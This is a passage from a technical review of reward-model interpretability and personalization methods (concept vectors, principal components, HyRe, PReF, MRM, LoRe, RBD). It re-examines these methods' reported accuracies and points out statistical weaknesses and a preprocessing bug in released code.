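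| Safety | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.424 |
| Values | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.444 |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.383 |

The first seven concepts exceed the baseline for the population direction, and the first five still do after the overlap is removed. Each concept is tested separately. Correcting for 11 tests would raise the threshold to about 0.044 (this calculation is not in the paper), and only the first five would exceed it.

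A random baseline can be too easy to beat, since directions learned from real text might overlap with most concept vectors. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues flipped each preference label with probability one half and refitted the direction. No concept then beat the baseline, so the alignment comes from what people chose.

It is also very small, since a cosine of 0.077 means that confidence accounts for 0.6% of the squared length of the direction. If the concepts were perpendicular to one another, all 11 together would account for 2.6%. The population direction points slightly towards several qualities that people can name, but nearly all of it is something else. Length alone does not explain the rest, because choosing the response with more words is only 50.8% accurate on 66,540 held-out pairs.

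In Eldagla and colleagues' results, removing the small overlap with the pretrained head barely changes the cosine for confidence and lowers the cosine for helpfulness by about a fifth. This contradicts the claim in their discussion that most of the alignment comes from that overlap.

Two directions with a small cosine can also give correlated scores. On Community Alignment, the population direction and the pretrained head have a cosine of only 0.055, but their scores for held-out pairs have a correlation of 0.75. On PRISM, the cosine is 0.012 and the correlation is 0.63. The reason is probably the same as for the two halves of the Community Alignment users. Scoring real preference pairs with each concept vector and correlating the results with the axis scores would be more informative than using the cosine.

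Large cosines can also mislead. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) calculated concept vectors for the same Skywork model. Their cosines with its pretrained head were 0.340 for agreement, 0.323 for verbosity, 0.290 for helpfulness, 0.287 for formality, 0.261 for confidence and 0.245 for hedging. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both cosines are positive, so someone who tested only one would have concluded that the model rewards it over the other. Perhaps the texts written to be high in either quality were also more elaborate or better written than the low ones, and the head rewards that.

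Nadaf also tried to show that the concepts affect the reward, by adding multiples of each concept vector to the model's internal state and measuring the change in reward. The reward changed linearly for every concept, with slopes from 0.71 for hedging to 1.00 for agreement. But dividing each slope by the corresponding cosine gives between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts. We would expect this if the vector were added just before the reward head, because a linear head multiplies its input by fixed weights. The slopes therefore seem to repeat the information in the cosines and don't show that the vectors represent the concepts.

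### The same concept from two language models

In the two sets of results for the Skywork model, helpfulness has cosines of 0.49 and 0.29 with the pretrained head. Some difference is natural because the researchers used different texts. Eldagla and colleagues measured how much the choice of writer matters by giving two language models identical prompts for six of their concepts. They also split each model's pairs in half and calculated a vector from each half to see how much of any difference was noise.

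| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors | Cosine between halves, first model | Cosine between halves, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.981 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 | 0.986 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 | 0.942 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 | 0.952 |
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 | 0.945 |

The average between models is 0.67, compared with about 0.95 between halves. Without repetition, the average between models would be 0.85. The two models' repetition vectors point in partly opposite directions, although Eldagla and colleagues read both sets of texts and found them correct. The models evidently write repetitive answers in different ways, and the differences outweigh what the two versions share.

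They argue that alignments of 0.03 to 0.08 are too small to trust when the concept vectors themselves agree at only 0.67, but these numbers measure different things, and a small cosine could still be stable. Its stability depends on how much the measured alignment changes when a different model writes the text. When they repeated the test with the second model's vectors, the concepts kept the same order, but diversity fell below the baseline. If the part of the vector that differs between the models were unrelated to the population direction, diversity's cosine should have fallen only to about 0.05, still above the baseline. So the first model's way of writing about diversity probably accounts for some of the original alignment.

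Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging each concept vector over several language models, which would reduce this problem but not remove tendencies that all the models share.

### Reading the strongest examples

The oldest way to name an axis is to look at what lies at its ends, as Koren and colleagues did with films. With text, this can be badly misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the sentences that score highest along directions in BERT's embedding space. Some of the directions were single coordinates, which they call neurons, and others were random. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-scoring or randomly drawn, and noted any pattern:

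| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest along one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction was as easy to interpret as a neuron. The patterns also changed with the collection of texts. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events with dates, and those from novels were about people handling documents and other objects. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

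Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to two causes. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the ten at the far end of any direction are likely to come from one neighbourhood and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbourhood at the far end differs between collections. BERT is an old model and the experiment was small, but both causes could well apply to the embeddings in current reward models. Finding jokes in the top pairs for head 9 might only mean that the preference data contains a cluster of jokes in that part of the space.

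Researchers can guard against this by writing the description down and testing it on other pairs, as Movva and colleagues did for their sparse features. Repeating the test on pairs from another dataset would be better, and random directions should go through the same procedure.

Lists of sparse features can mislead in a similar way. Eldagla and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on PRISM responses and found the 50 features that best matched the population direction and the 50 that best matched the pretrained head. Their overlap scores imply that the two lists share one feature on PRISM and two on Community Alignment. The two directions score responses similarly, but someone reading these lists would probably conclude that the directions reward different things. How well a feature matches a direction doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs or how much it varies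 between two responses. Ranking features by how much they contribute to real reward differences would correct this.

### Why overlapping attributes cannot have perpendicular axes

Better tests would not rescue a one-to-one match between principal components and attributes, because the attributes overlap too much. Eldagla and colleagues measured the overlap among their 11 concepts by calculating an effective rank. Put the concept vectors in a matrix, take its singular values, and divide each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is

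exp(−∑ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

For vectors of equal length, the effective rank equals the number of vectors if they are all perpendicular, and 1 if they all point the same way. The 11 concepts had an effective rank of 3.48. Five concepts related to general quality had an effective rank of 1.54, and the vectors for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98. Adding stylistic concepts and dropping most of the quality ones raised the effective rank to 5.19 for 12 concepts.

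Nadaf found something similar with directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in the Skywork model and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so attributes can overlap even in a reward model with separate outputs for 19 objectives.

Principal components must be perpendicular. Suppose attributes A and B have directions with a cosine of c. If one axis matches A exactly, no perpendicular axis can have a cosine above √(1 − c²) with B. Tilting both axes by the same amount gives a compromise, but each axis then also points partly towards the other attribute. These figures follow from the geometry:

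| Cosine between A and B | Best match for B if the first axis matches A exactly | Match of each axis with its own attribute, if both compromise | Match of each axis with the other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, so if one axis matches safety exactly, no other axis can properly be called "values".

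Even perpendicular directions may not match attributes that people can name. Principal components are perpendicular, and their scores are also uncorrelated over the pairs used to find them. Suppose that creativity and storytelling vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, because the more creative response usually tells the better story. For these two qualities alone, the first component is their sum, with 90% of the variance, and the second is their difference, with 10%. People might call the first "good writing", but no one would think to name the second, which contrasts creative responses that tell a poor story with conventional ones that tell a good story. This mixing of correlated qualities may be why head 0 in the Llama model is the best at chat, safety, reasoning and scientific rigour.

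The same difficulty arises in other fields. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) looks for skills in language models' scores on many tests, and compares principal components with factor analysis, which models only the variation that several tests share. The principal components mixed shared variation with variation specific to single tests, so each one drew a little from many tests and was harder to interpret. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which studies preferences between images, includes a method that does not keep the axes perpendicular. It groups highly correlated attributes and treats each group as one dimension, so an image with four of the ten attributes in a group scores 0.4 on that dimension. The dimensions are easy to interpret, but the method requires attribute labels for every image.

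Principal components can match human categories when a few broad qualities dominate. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analyses the directions a language model uses for 385 personality traits. Two components cover 59% of the variance, and the traits at their ends suggest that one represents intellectual refinement and competence, and the other warmth. A 1968 study supports these names, since it found an intellectual axis and a social axis in people's judgements of which trait words are similar. A comparable check for preference data would be to ask people which reasons for choosing a response are alike, and compare the axes in their answers with the principal components.

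## Fitting a new user or context from a few comparisons

Axes that don't match any attribute we can name can still be useful if some combination of them predicts a person's choices. Even five comparisons may be enough to weight a small set of ready-made heads. Luo and colleagues use principal components as the heads. PReF and a more recent method, Meta Reward Modeling, first learn a reward basis from many users and then estimate a few weights for each new user.

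### Weighting heads by their losses

Luo and colleagues take their weighting rule from Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe), which Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, apply to an ensemble of 100 trained reward heads. The heads share one network and learn from the same preference data. Each also includes a fixed component with random weights, so heads that agree on the training pairs can still disagree about new ones. Given a few labelled pairs from a new user or test category, head k gets the weight

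exp(−Lₖ) / ∑ⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where Lₖ is the number of new pairs that the head gets wrong. The combined reward is the weighted sum of all the heads, which themselves stay fixed.

Luo and colleagues use the same formula, but their L is the average Bradley–Terry loss instead of a total of errors. The table gives some weights under each rule, before dividing by the total:

| Head's performance on the new pairs | Averaged loss, any number of pairs | Summed errors, 4 pairs | Summed errors, 10 pairs |
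|---|---|---|---|
| Right every time, by 3 units of reward | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Right every time, by 1 unit | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Right half the time, by tiny margins | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Wrong every time, by 1 unit | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| Wrong every time, by 3 units | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

With averaging, a perfect head has a loss of zero and a weight of 1, while a head that scores both responses in every pair equally has a loss of ln 2 and a weight of ½. A perfect head therefore counts only twice as much as an uninformative one, however many comparisons the user makes. A bad head can lose almost all its weight, so the rule mainly discards wrong heads. With summed errors, evidence accumulates, and after ten pairs a head with no errors has 148 times the weight of one with five.

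Averaging over N pairs is the same as dividing the summed loss by N. Lee and colleagues tried dividing their summed errors by various constants and found that 5 or more made the weights too even and reduced the gains. They also tried summing the Bradley–Terry loss instead of counting errors. On RewardBench pairs about questions a chatbot shouldn't answer, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with the error count, but only to 62.3% with the Bradley–Terry loss. They blame outliers, because a single confidently wrong prediction can remove a good head. Averaging reduces this problem. A loss of 10 on one pair divides a head's weight by about 22,000 if the losses are summed, and by about 7 if they are averaged over five pairs.

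The even weights also matter less for principal components than for HyRe's heads, because each component partly cancels its reverse. Their weights have a ratio of exp(m), where m is the average lead of the chosen responses, so what remains is a fraction tanh(m/2) of their combined weight. This is 5% for a lead of 0.1 and 46% for a lead of 1. For small leads it is close to m/2, so the combined reward head is roughly proportional to

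∑ᵢ mᵢuᵢ,

where the sum runs over the 50 components. This is the average difference vector of the new user's pairs, restricted to the space that the components span. (The calculation follows from the formula and is not in the paper. It ignores the details of how Luo and colleagues rescale the features before weighting.)

If this is right, the choice of axes within that space hardly matters here either, and successful adaptation is not evidence for the individual components. It would still be evidence for the space, since leaving out 1,998 of Gemma-2B's 2,048 directions removes much of the noise in an average of only five pairs. Luo and colleagues do not report a comparison with the obvious baseline, which would use the average difference vector as the reward head without restricting it to the principal components.

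### What reweighting gained

Luo and colleagues tested adaptation on the categories of RewardBench and RPR. For each category, they drew a few labelled pairs at random, 15 on RewardBench and five on RPR, set the weights, and measured accuracy on the category. They repeated this 20 times with new draws. The comparison methods included 100 random directions, weighted by the same rule. This table shows the average accuracy over the categories, with the better of two kinds of random direction where they tried both:

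| Embeddings from | Test set | Trained head | Random directions | Principal components | Share of the gain that random directions achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 | 72% |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 | 67% |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 | 36% |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.885 | None |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 | None |
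| Gemma-2-9b-it | RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.830 | 15% |

The largest improvement, from 0.714 to 0.900, depends least on using principal components, since random directions achieve 72% of it. With the other two models, random directions help far less and sometimes make results worse. Embedding size may be one reason, since a hundred random directions span about 5% of the dimensions in Gemma-2B's embedding but only 2.4% of those in Llama's. Principal components always do better than random directions, so the leading components seem to be a good space to search for a new preference.

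The distribution used to draw the random directions also affects the result. On RPR with Gemma-2B, directions with uniformly distributed entries reached 0.848, while those with normally distributed entries reached only 0.771. Luo and colleagues mention adding reverses for the principal components but not for the random directions. If the random directions had no reverses, their nearly equal weights would add an arbitrary fixed direction to the combined head. A fair comparison would then use 50 random directions and their reverses.

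On RewardBench with Llama, the whole gain comes from difficult chat, where accuracy rose from 0.684 to 0.755. Accuracy on chat, safety and reasoning fell slightly. The trained head also had no access to the labelled pairs from each category, so part of the gain may come from extra information about the test, which any adaptive method could use.

The "users" in these tests are benchmark categories. Someone whose preferences matched the humour category would choose the funnier response nearly every time and care about nothing else. Five comparisons can reveal this preference because they all point in much the same direction. A real person's five choices might concern five different subjects and be partly random, so their average would predict the sixth much less well. The tests are therefore better evidence about adapting to a known context, such as a comedy-writing tool, than about adapting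 to a person.

Luo and colleagues also tested an ensemble of trained heads based on HyRe, which gained almost nothing. Its scores on RPR had a standard deviation of 0.000 over the 20 draws, so the choice of examples made no visible difference. They conclude that the trained heads lack diversity, but their use of an averaged loss could also be the cause. If all the heads are moderately good, with losses between 0.5 and 0.6, the heads' weights differ by at most about 10%, and there are no reversed heads to cancel what the heads have in common.

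With summed errors, Lee and colleagues got modest gains from trained heads. Their two-billion-parameter ensemble was right on 87.1% of RewardBench with equal weights, 86.5% after one example from each test distribution, 88.5% after five and 89.7% after ten. The original reward model alone scored 88.4%. For an eight-billion-parameter model, ten examples raised the score from 94.0% to 95.0%. Weights chosen with the test labels reached 93.1% for the smaller model and 97.2% for the larger, so the ensembles contained better combinations than those found with a few examples.

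Their experiment with HH-RLHF shows how much reweighting a fixed set of heads can achieve. With equal weights, the ensemble was 66.3% accurate on helpfulness pairs and 50.9% on harmlessness pairs. Reweighting it with harmlessness examples changed these to 64.2% and 57.7%. A model fine-tuned on the harmlessness data reached 73.3% on harmlessness but only 32.1% on helpfulness. Reweighting thus closed about 30% of the gap in harmlessness accuracy between the ensemble and the fine-tuned model, while lowering helpfulness accuracy by 2.1 points. No weighting can produce a preference that the heads do not contain, and Lee and colleagues found no benefit on four datasets where the kind of input changed rather than the preference.

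### Learning base functions and choosing questions

PReF uses functions learned from differences between users, instead of directions that happen to vary or heads that happen to disagree. Shenfeld and colleagues learn them in four steps:

1. Put the judgements in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if the user preferred the second.
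2. Factorise the table with a singular value decomposition, which gives every user K weights and every pair K scores, as in the film-rating models.
3. Train a neural network to predict a pair's K scores from the text, so that it can score responses outside the table.
4. Adjust the network and the user weights together to make the observed choices more probable under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty on large user weights.

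The factorisation treats noisy yes-or-no answers as if they were probabilities, so its result is only a starting point. This starting point is still much more stable than random values, especially for new users.

For a new user, PReF keeps the K functions fixed and estimates signed weights w by penalised logistic regression. It also chooses the questions. Write u for the K differences in score between the two responses in a pair. After each answer, PReF calculates

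H = ∑ σ′(wᵀu)uuᵀ + βI,

where the sum covers the pairs answered so far, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and β is the strength of the penalty. H is large in directions that the answers have already tested. The next question is the pair with the largest value of uᵀH⁻¹u, which measures how uncertain its predicted reward difference still is.

Suppose the two functions are brevity and formality, and Ana has judged four pairs that each differ only by one unit of brevity. If her estimated weight on brevity is 1 and β is 0.1, H is about 0.89 for brevity and 0.1 for formality. The uncertainty is then 1.1 for another brevity pair and 10 for a pair that differs by one unit of formality, so PReF selects the formality pair. The slope σ′ is close to zero when the answer is easy to predict, so Ana's choice between extremely long and extremely short responses would add little information about her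 weights.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way were more useful than 40 random ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues also aim to ask fewer questions, by letting people correct statements about themselves. PReF needs only the user's choices, but its base functions must cover what the user cares about.

Learning those functions requires many users to judge the same pairs of responses, and PRISM's users rarely do. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore simulated the judgements with GPT-4o. The Attributes dataset uses seven pairs of opposed traits, such as verbose and concise, formal and informal, and polite and rude. Each simulated user prefers two traits from different pairs, which gives 84 possible users, and all of them judge the same 100 response pairs. For the other dataset, GPT-4o played real PRISM participants using their profiles. It judged each response pair as 50 different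 people, giving about 110,000 judgements in total.

The claim that ten answers are enough comes from these simulations. This table compares PReF with VPL and PAL on Attributes:

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper describes these figures as win rates over unpersonalised responses in one place and as AUC in another. Either way, PReF gained only two points from the second ten answers, and VPL was just as good with five. In the PRISM simulation, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones in 76.7% of comparisons after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Responses based on instructions that the participants had written for a chatbot won 61.9%. A reward model trained on a single simulated user needed over 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy.

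Ten well-chosen questions can easily identify a preference based on two traits. GPT-4o supplied user preferences that a few reward functions can represent, and a language model also judged the win rates. The experiments show that the method quickly finds a simple preference when one exists, but not how many questions a person with more complicated or less consistent preferences would have to answer.

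Because Shenfeld and colleagues chose the traits in Attributes, they could check whether PReF recovered them. They calculated principal components of the base functions' scores and asked GPT-4 to describe the responses at both ends of each component. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", both close to traits in the simulation. Matching known traits supports these names better than extreme examples alone would. But the response pairs were written to differ in these traits, so the traits should also account for much of the variation in the text.

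### The test with volunteers

PReF's best-known result is a 67% win rate over GPT-4o in a test with real people. There were 28 volunteers according to the main text, but a chart in the appendix covers 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, with two responses to each. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons to estimate the volunteer's weights, so the test used 15 answers rather than the ten in the paper's abstract. The other 15 prompts were selected at random, and the volunteers did not know that these served a different purpose.

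In the second half, one response was GPT-4o's ordinary answer. To produce the other, GPT-4o revised that answer many times, each time with a random pair of traits, and PReF picked the revision with the highest predicted reward for the volunteer. It is impressive that the base functions transferred to people at all, since they came from the simulated Attributes users.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 57.4% to 76.6%, about twice as wide as 420 independent judgements would give, so the volunteers evidently differed a lot. According to the appendix, some preferred the personalised response almost every time, and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven kinds of trait included nothing the nearly indifferent volunteers cared about.

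Revising the ordinary answer keeps the two responses similar in content, but it also means that only the personalised responses were revised. If these volunteers all liked, say, concise and confident answers, the same revision could have beaten the baseline for nearly everybody. The base functions can represent such shared tastes, and the pool included traits like "rude" and "uncertain", so some possible revisions would have appealed to few people. The 67% is therefore evidence that PReF improved on GPT-4o's default for this group, but it doesn't show whether PReF did so by fitting individual tastes or shared ones. Showing each volunteer some revisions chosen for another volunteer would have tested this.

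### Starting weights designed for quick adaptation

PReF and LoRe learn their reward functions to fit existing users and then hope that a few answers will be enough for the next one. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) makes quick adaptation the training objective. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, represent each user by weights on two shared reward functions, and give all users the same starting weights w₀. Training repeats these steps:

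1. Take a small batch of users and split each one's pairs into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%).
2. Starting from w₀, change each user's weights by one gradient step on the support set.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on the query set.
4. Adjust w₀ and the two reward functions to reduce that loss.

The fourth step is to look for a w₀ from which a single gradient step gives good predictions, even if w₀ itself predicts less well. This is the idea behind model-agnostic meta-learning, a technique from 2017. Fitting a new user then takes only one or a few gradient steps, and staying close to w₀ limits overfitting.

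Cai and colleagues also give more influence to users whom the model predicts badly. They multiply each user's query loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where the threshold τ separates the half of the batch that is harder to predict from the easier half, and γ is 0.5. Their batches contain only two users. If the losses are 0.5 and 0.9 and τ is halfway between them, the factors are 0.40 and 0.60, so the harder user's loss gets 1.5 times the weight. Keeping only the harder users, or emphasising the hardest tenth, gave worse results. A high loss can also mean that a user chooses carelessly, in which case the extra weight would only add noise.

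They tested MRM on two datasets of real choices. From PRISM they kept 1,287 users with at least six conversations, and from Reddit TLDR 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons. They trained on half of the users and adapted to the other half, using 50 pairs per new user on Reddit TLDR and half of each new user's data on PRISM. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over all users and 20 random splits:

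| Method | Embeddings | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs per training user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pooled reward | Skywork V1 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| VPL | Skywork V1 | 64.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | Skywork V1 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| MRM | Skywork V1 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| MRM | Skywork V2 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

The paper's main reported improvements are about 1.5% over the best alternative, but MRM uses the newer V2 embeddings in that comparison, while the alternatives mostly use V1. With the same embeddings, MRM beats the pooled reward by only 0.5 points on PRISM and by only 1.0 and 1.2 points on Reddit TLDR. None of the other personalised methods clearly beats the pooled reward on PRISM.

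Even MRM's advantage may not come from personal weights. Cai and colleagues report using Adam for the adaptation step, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A change of 0.001 hardly affects the ranking of responses unless the starting weights are tiny or the two reward functions nearly cancel. Accuracy for new users did rise with the number of examples, which suggests that adaptation has some effect. However, the results table has no row for w₀ without adaptation, which would be needed to measure that effect.

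LoRe's original paper reports higher accuracies than the table does, including for new users with few examples. However, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports that LoRe's developers have confirmed that a bug in their released preprocessing code affected those numbers. MRM may have reused part of this code. The two projects evidently select PRISM users by the same rule, since LoRe learned its basis from 643 users, which is half of MRM's 1,287, rounded down. But MRM's released code prepares both datasets with its own scripts, and the 63.0% it reports for LoRe on PRISM does not look inflated. The bug probably does not explain MRM's results, although only a comparison of the two sets of scripts could rule it out.

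Removing meta-learning from MRM lowered accuracy on new PRISM users the most, from 64.9% to 63.1%. Accuracy fell to 63.8% when a single neural network replaced the two weighted reward functions, and to 64.5% without the emphasis on hard users. Using more than two reward functions brought no noticeable gain. The emphasis on hard users raised accuracy by only 0.7 points for the worst-predicted tenth of users, whom it should help most, compared with 0.4 points for all users.

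Cai and colleagues present the accuracy for these users as a measure of robustness, but chance could produce most of the differences between users. MRM was right on 37.9% of pairs for the worst tenth of new PRISM users, 43.9% for the worst fifth and 53.2% for the worst half. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, at 65%, and each user had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 38% by chance, the worst fifth 44% and the worst half 53%. With 15 test pairs per user, the median in the PRISM split that *Reward Basis Decomposition* uses, chance would still account for about two thirds of the variance in accuracy between users. Many of the "hard" users probably scored low by chance on their few test pairs.

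## Whether individual differences can be recovered from real preference data

MRM beats a single pooled reward by only half a percentage point on PRISM, so either the method is weak or PRISM contains little information about individual taste. LoRe's published results suggest a much larger individual signal. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe reaches 71.0% accuracy on PRISM with about four comparisons per person, compared with 62.5% for a single reward.

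### LoRe's published results

Bose and colleagues split the users of each dataset into two equal groups. They learned the reward basis from one group, then fitted weights for the other group from a few pairs per person. These accuracies cover both groups and are averages over 20 runs:

| Dataset | Users per group | Pairs per training user | Pairs per new user | Pretrained reward model | Single reward | LoRe |
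|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 77.3% | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 | 100 | 50 | 56.8% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 | 150 | 50 | 56.8% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 643 | 3.84 | 3.87 | 58.0% | 62.5% | 71.0% |

In the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, each simulated user follows one of ten reward models almost exclusively. LoRe's advantage shrinks to 2.8 points when the users are more alike.

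On PRISM, LoRe gained ten points over a single reward for new users, using fewer than four comparisons from each. LoRe was 71.0% accurate for both training users and new ones, while PAL was 70.8% accurate for training users but only 59.0% for new ones. Surprisingly, the gain was larger on PRISM than on Reddit TLDR, the other dataset with real people, even though PRISM has far less data per person. This could be because PRISM covers controversial topics, whereas the Reddit TLDR workers followed a strict rubric.

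### A fault in the released code

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* used LoRe's public code as a baseline, and Eldagla and colleagues found two faults in the code. The more serious one was that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the language model's input had brackets and quotation marks around the rejected response but not the chosen one.

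A reward head can get every such pair right using a single direction that detects the brackets. The held-out pairs had the same fault, so testing on them gave about 98% accuracy and did not reveal the problem. All the functions in the reward basis converged on this direction. Eldagla and colleagues then formatted both responses the same way and discarded the 151 conversation turns (out of 12,999) that had no rejected response. Accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the pretrained reward model.

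The other fault affected the pretrained reward model. The code was meant to extract the model's reward head, but it loaded the network without one and used a column from an internal layer instead. Any comparison with the "pretrained model" in that code therefore used an arbitrary direction.

Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the preprocessing bug affected LoRe's published accuracies, but they don't say how much it affected each table. The bug affected at least the PRISM data, since Eldagla and colleagues had to discard their own first set of PRISM embeddings. Bose and colleagues also presented LoRe as a poster at a workshop on models of human feedback, and they do not seem to have published a correction.

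But the fault does not fully explain the published numbers. An ordinary reward head could detect brackets as easily as LoRe, so if every pair had the fault, both methods should have scored close to 98%. The published PRISM figures are 62.5% and 71.0%. Perhaps only some of the pairs had the fault, or the experiments used a different version of the code. Without the original embeddings, nobody can tell how much of the 8.5-point gain is real.

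Two other groups have since compared LoRe with a single reward on their own versions of the data. Cai and colleagues did so for their paper on MRM, using frozen embeddings as in the original experiments. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives LoRe's accuracy minus that of a single reward, in percentage points:

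| Dataset | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | +7.4 | not tested | −1.4 |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 pairs | +5.6 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs | +2.8 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| PRISM | +8.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 |

Neither group reproduced the gain on PRISM, and both found a much smaller gain on Reddit TLDR. The negative result on PersonalLLM is harder to interpret. Its users are constructed in a way that fits LoRe's assumptions, so the result may be due to a poor match between the fine-tuned network and the method.

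### Separating shared and individual preferences

Eldagla and colleagues also propose their own estimator, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). It splits each user's weights into a population term w̄, the same for everyone, and a deviation δᵤ. With V as the matrix of reward functions, user u has the reward head

V(w̄ + δᵤ).

For Ana and Ben, the population term represents their shared taste for formality, and the deviations represent their opposite tastes in brevity. Setting all deviations to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population. Comparing its accuracy with the full model's measures how much the deviations contribute.

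The weights can have either sign, unlike LoRe's. Training minimises

−(1/n) ∑ log σ(zᵀV(w̄ + δᵤ)) + λ_pop‖Vw̄‖² + (λ_δ/N) ∑ᵤ ‖Vδᵤ‖²,

where n is the number of pairs from all users and N is the number of users. The first term fits the choices, and someone with 250 pairs counts five times as much as someone with 50. The second term keeps the population head short, and the third does the same for the deviations. Because the penalties apply to reward heads instead of weights, rotating the basis does not change them.

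The two penalties also determine how training divides a preference between the shared and individual parts. It follows from the formula, though the paper doesn't state it, that for fixed user heads the objective is smallest when the population head equals their average multiplied by λ_δ/(λ_pop + λ_δ). Eldagla and colleagues chose λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10 using validation data, so the population head should be 99.9% of the average. The value 10 was the strongest penalty in their grid, which could mean that the validation data favoured small deviations, but accuracy differed by only about 0.1 points between settings.

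### Accuracy with and without the user terms

The main experiment used 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per annotator. The embeddings came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the same reward model used in the concept tests. Eldagla and colleagues kept all pairs from a conversation turn together when dividing the data, so a chosen response could not appear in both the training and test sets. They fitted both methods at ranks from 1 to 20, with five random starting points.

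The pretrained reward model was 64.0% accurate. RBD was 3.0 points better, and LoRe was 3.2 points worse at ranks of 5 and above. LoRe clearly overfitted, with 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but only about 61% on new ones. RBD's accuracy was 72.5% on training pairs and 67% on new ones. RBD's penalties therefore probably explain much of the gap between the methods. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without its optional pull towards the pretrained head, as its published objective specifies, and did not test LoRe with penalties like RBD's.

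The user terms changed RBD's accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across ranks and starting points. This is a net difference of about six of the 9,010 held-out pairs. The result was no better for the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

To check whether the penalty had suppressed real individual differences, they varied λ_δ from 0 to 16 and found no gain at any value. The run at zero is less informative than it looks. With no penalty on the deviations, the objective is smallest when the population head is zero and the deviations account for the whole reward. At that solution, setting the deviations to zero should have reduced the model to guessing. It made no difference, so training must have stopped far from that solution. The runs with small positive penalties are less affected by this problem.

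They also tested new users, who are the main reason for learning a basis. They learned V and w̄ from 140 annotators, froze both, and fitted a deviation for each of 60 others:

| Pairs from each new user | Population head | With a fitted deviation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

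Adaptation never helped, but the population head alone beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points on people it had not been fitted to. The new users may have revealed less about their preferences than the numbers of pairs suggest. An annotator who picks one of four responses can produce three pairs with that single choice, so five pairs may come from only two choices, and 50 pairs from about 17.

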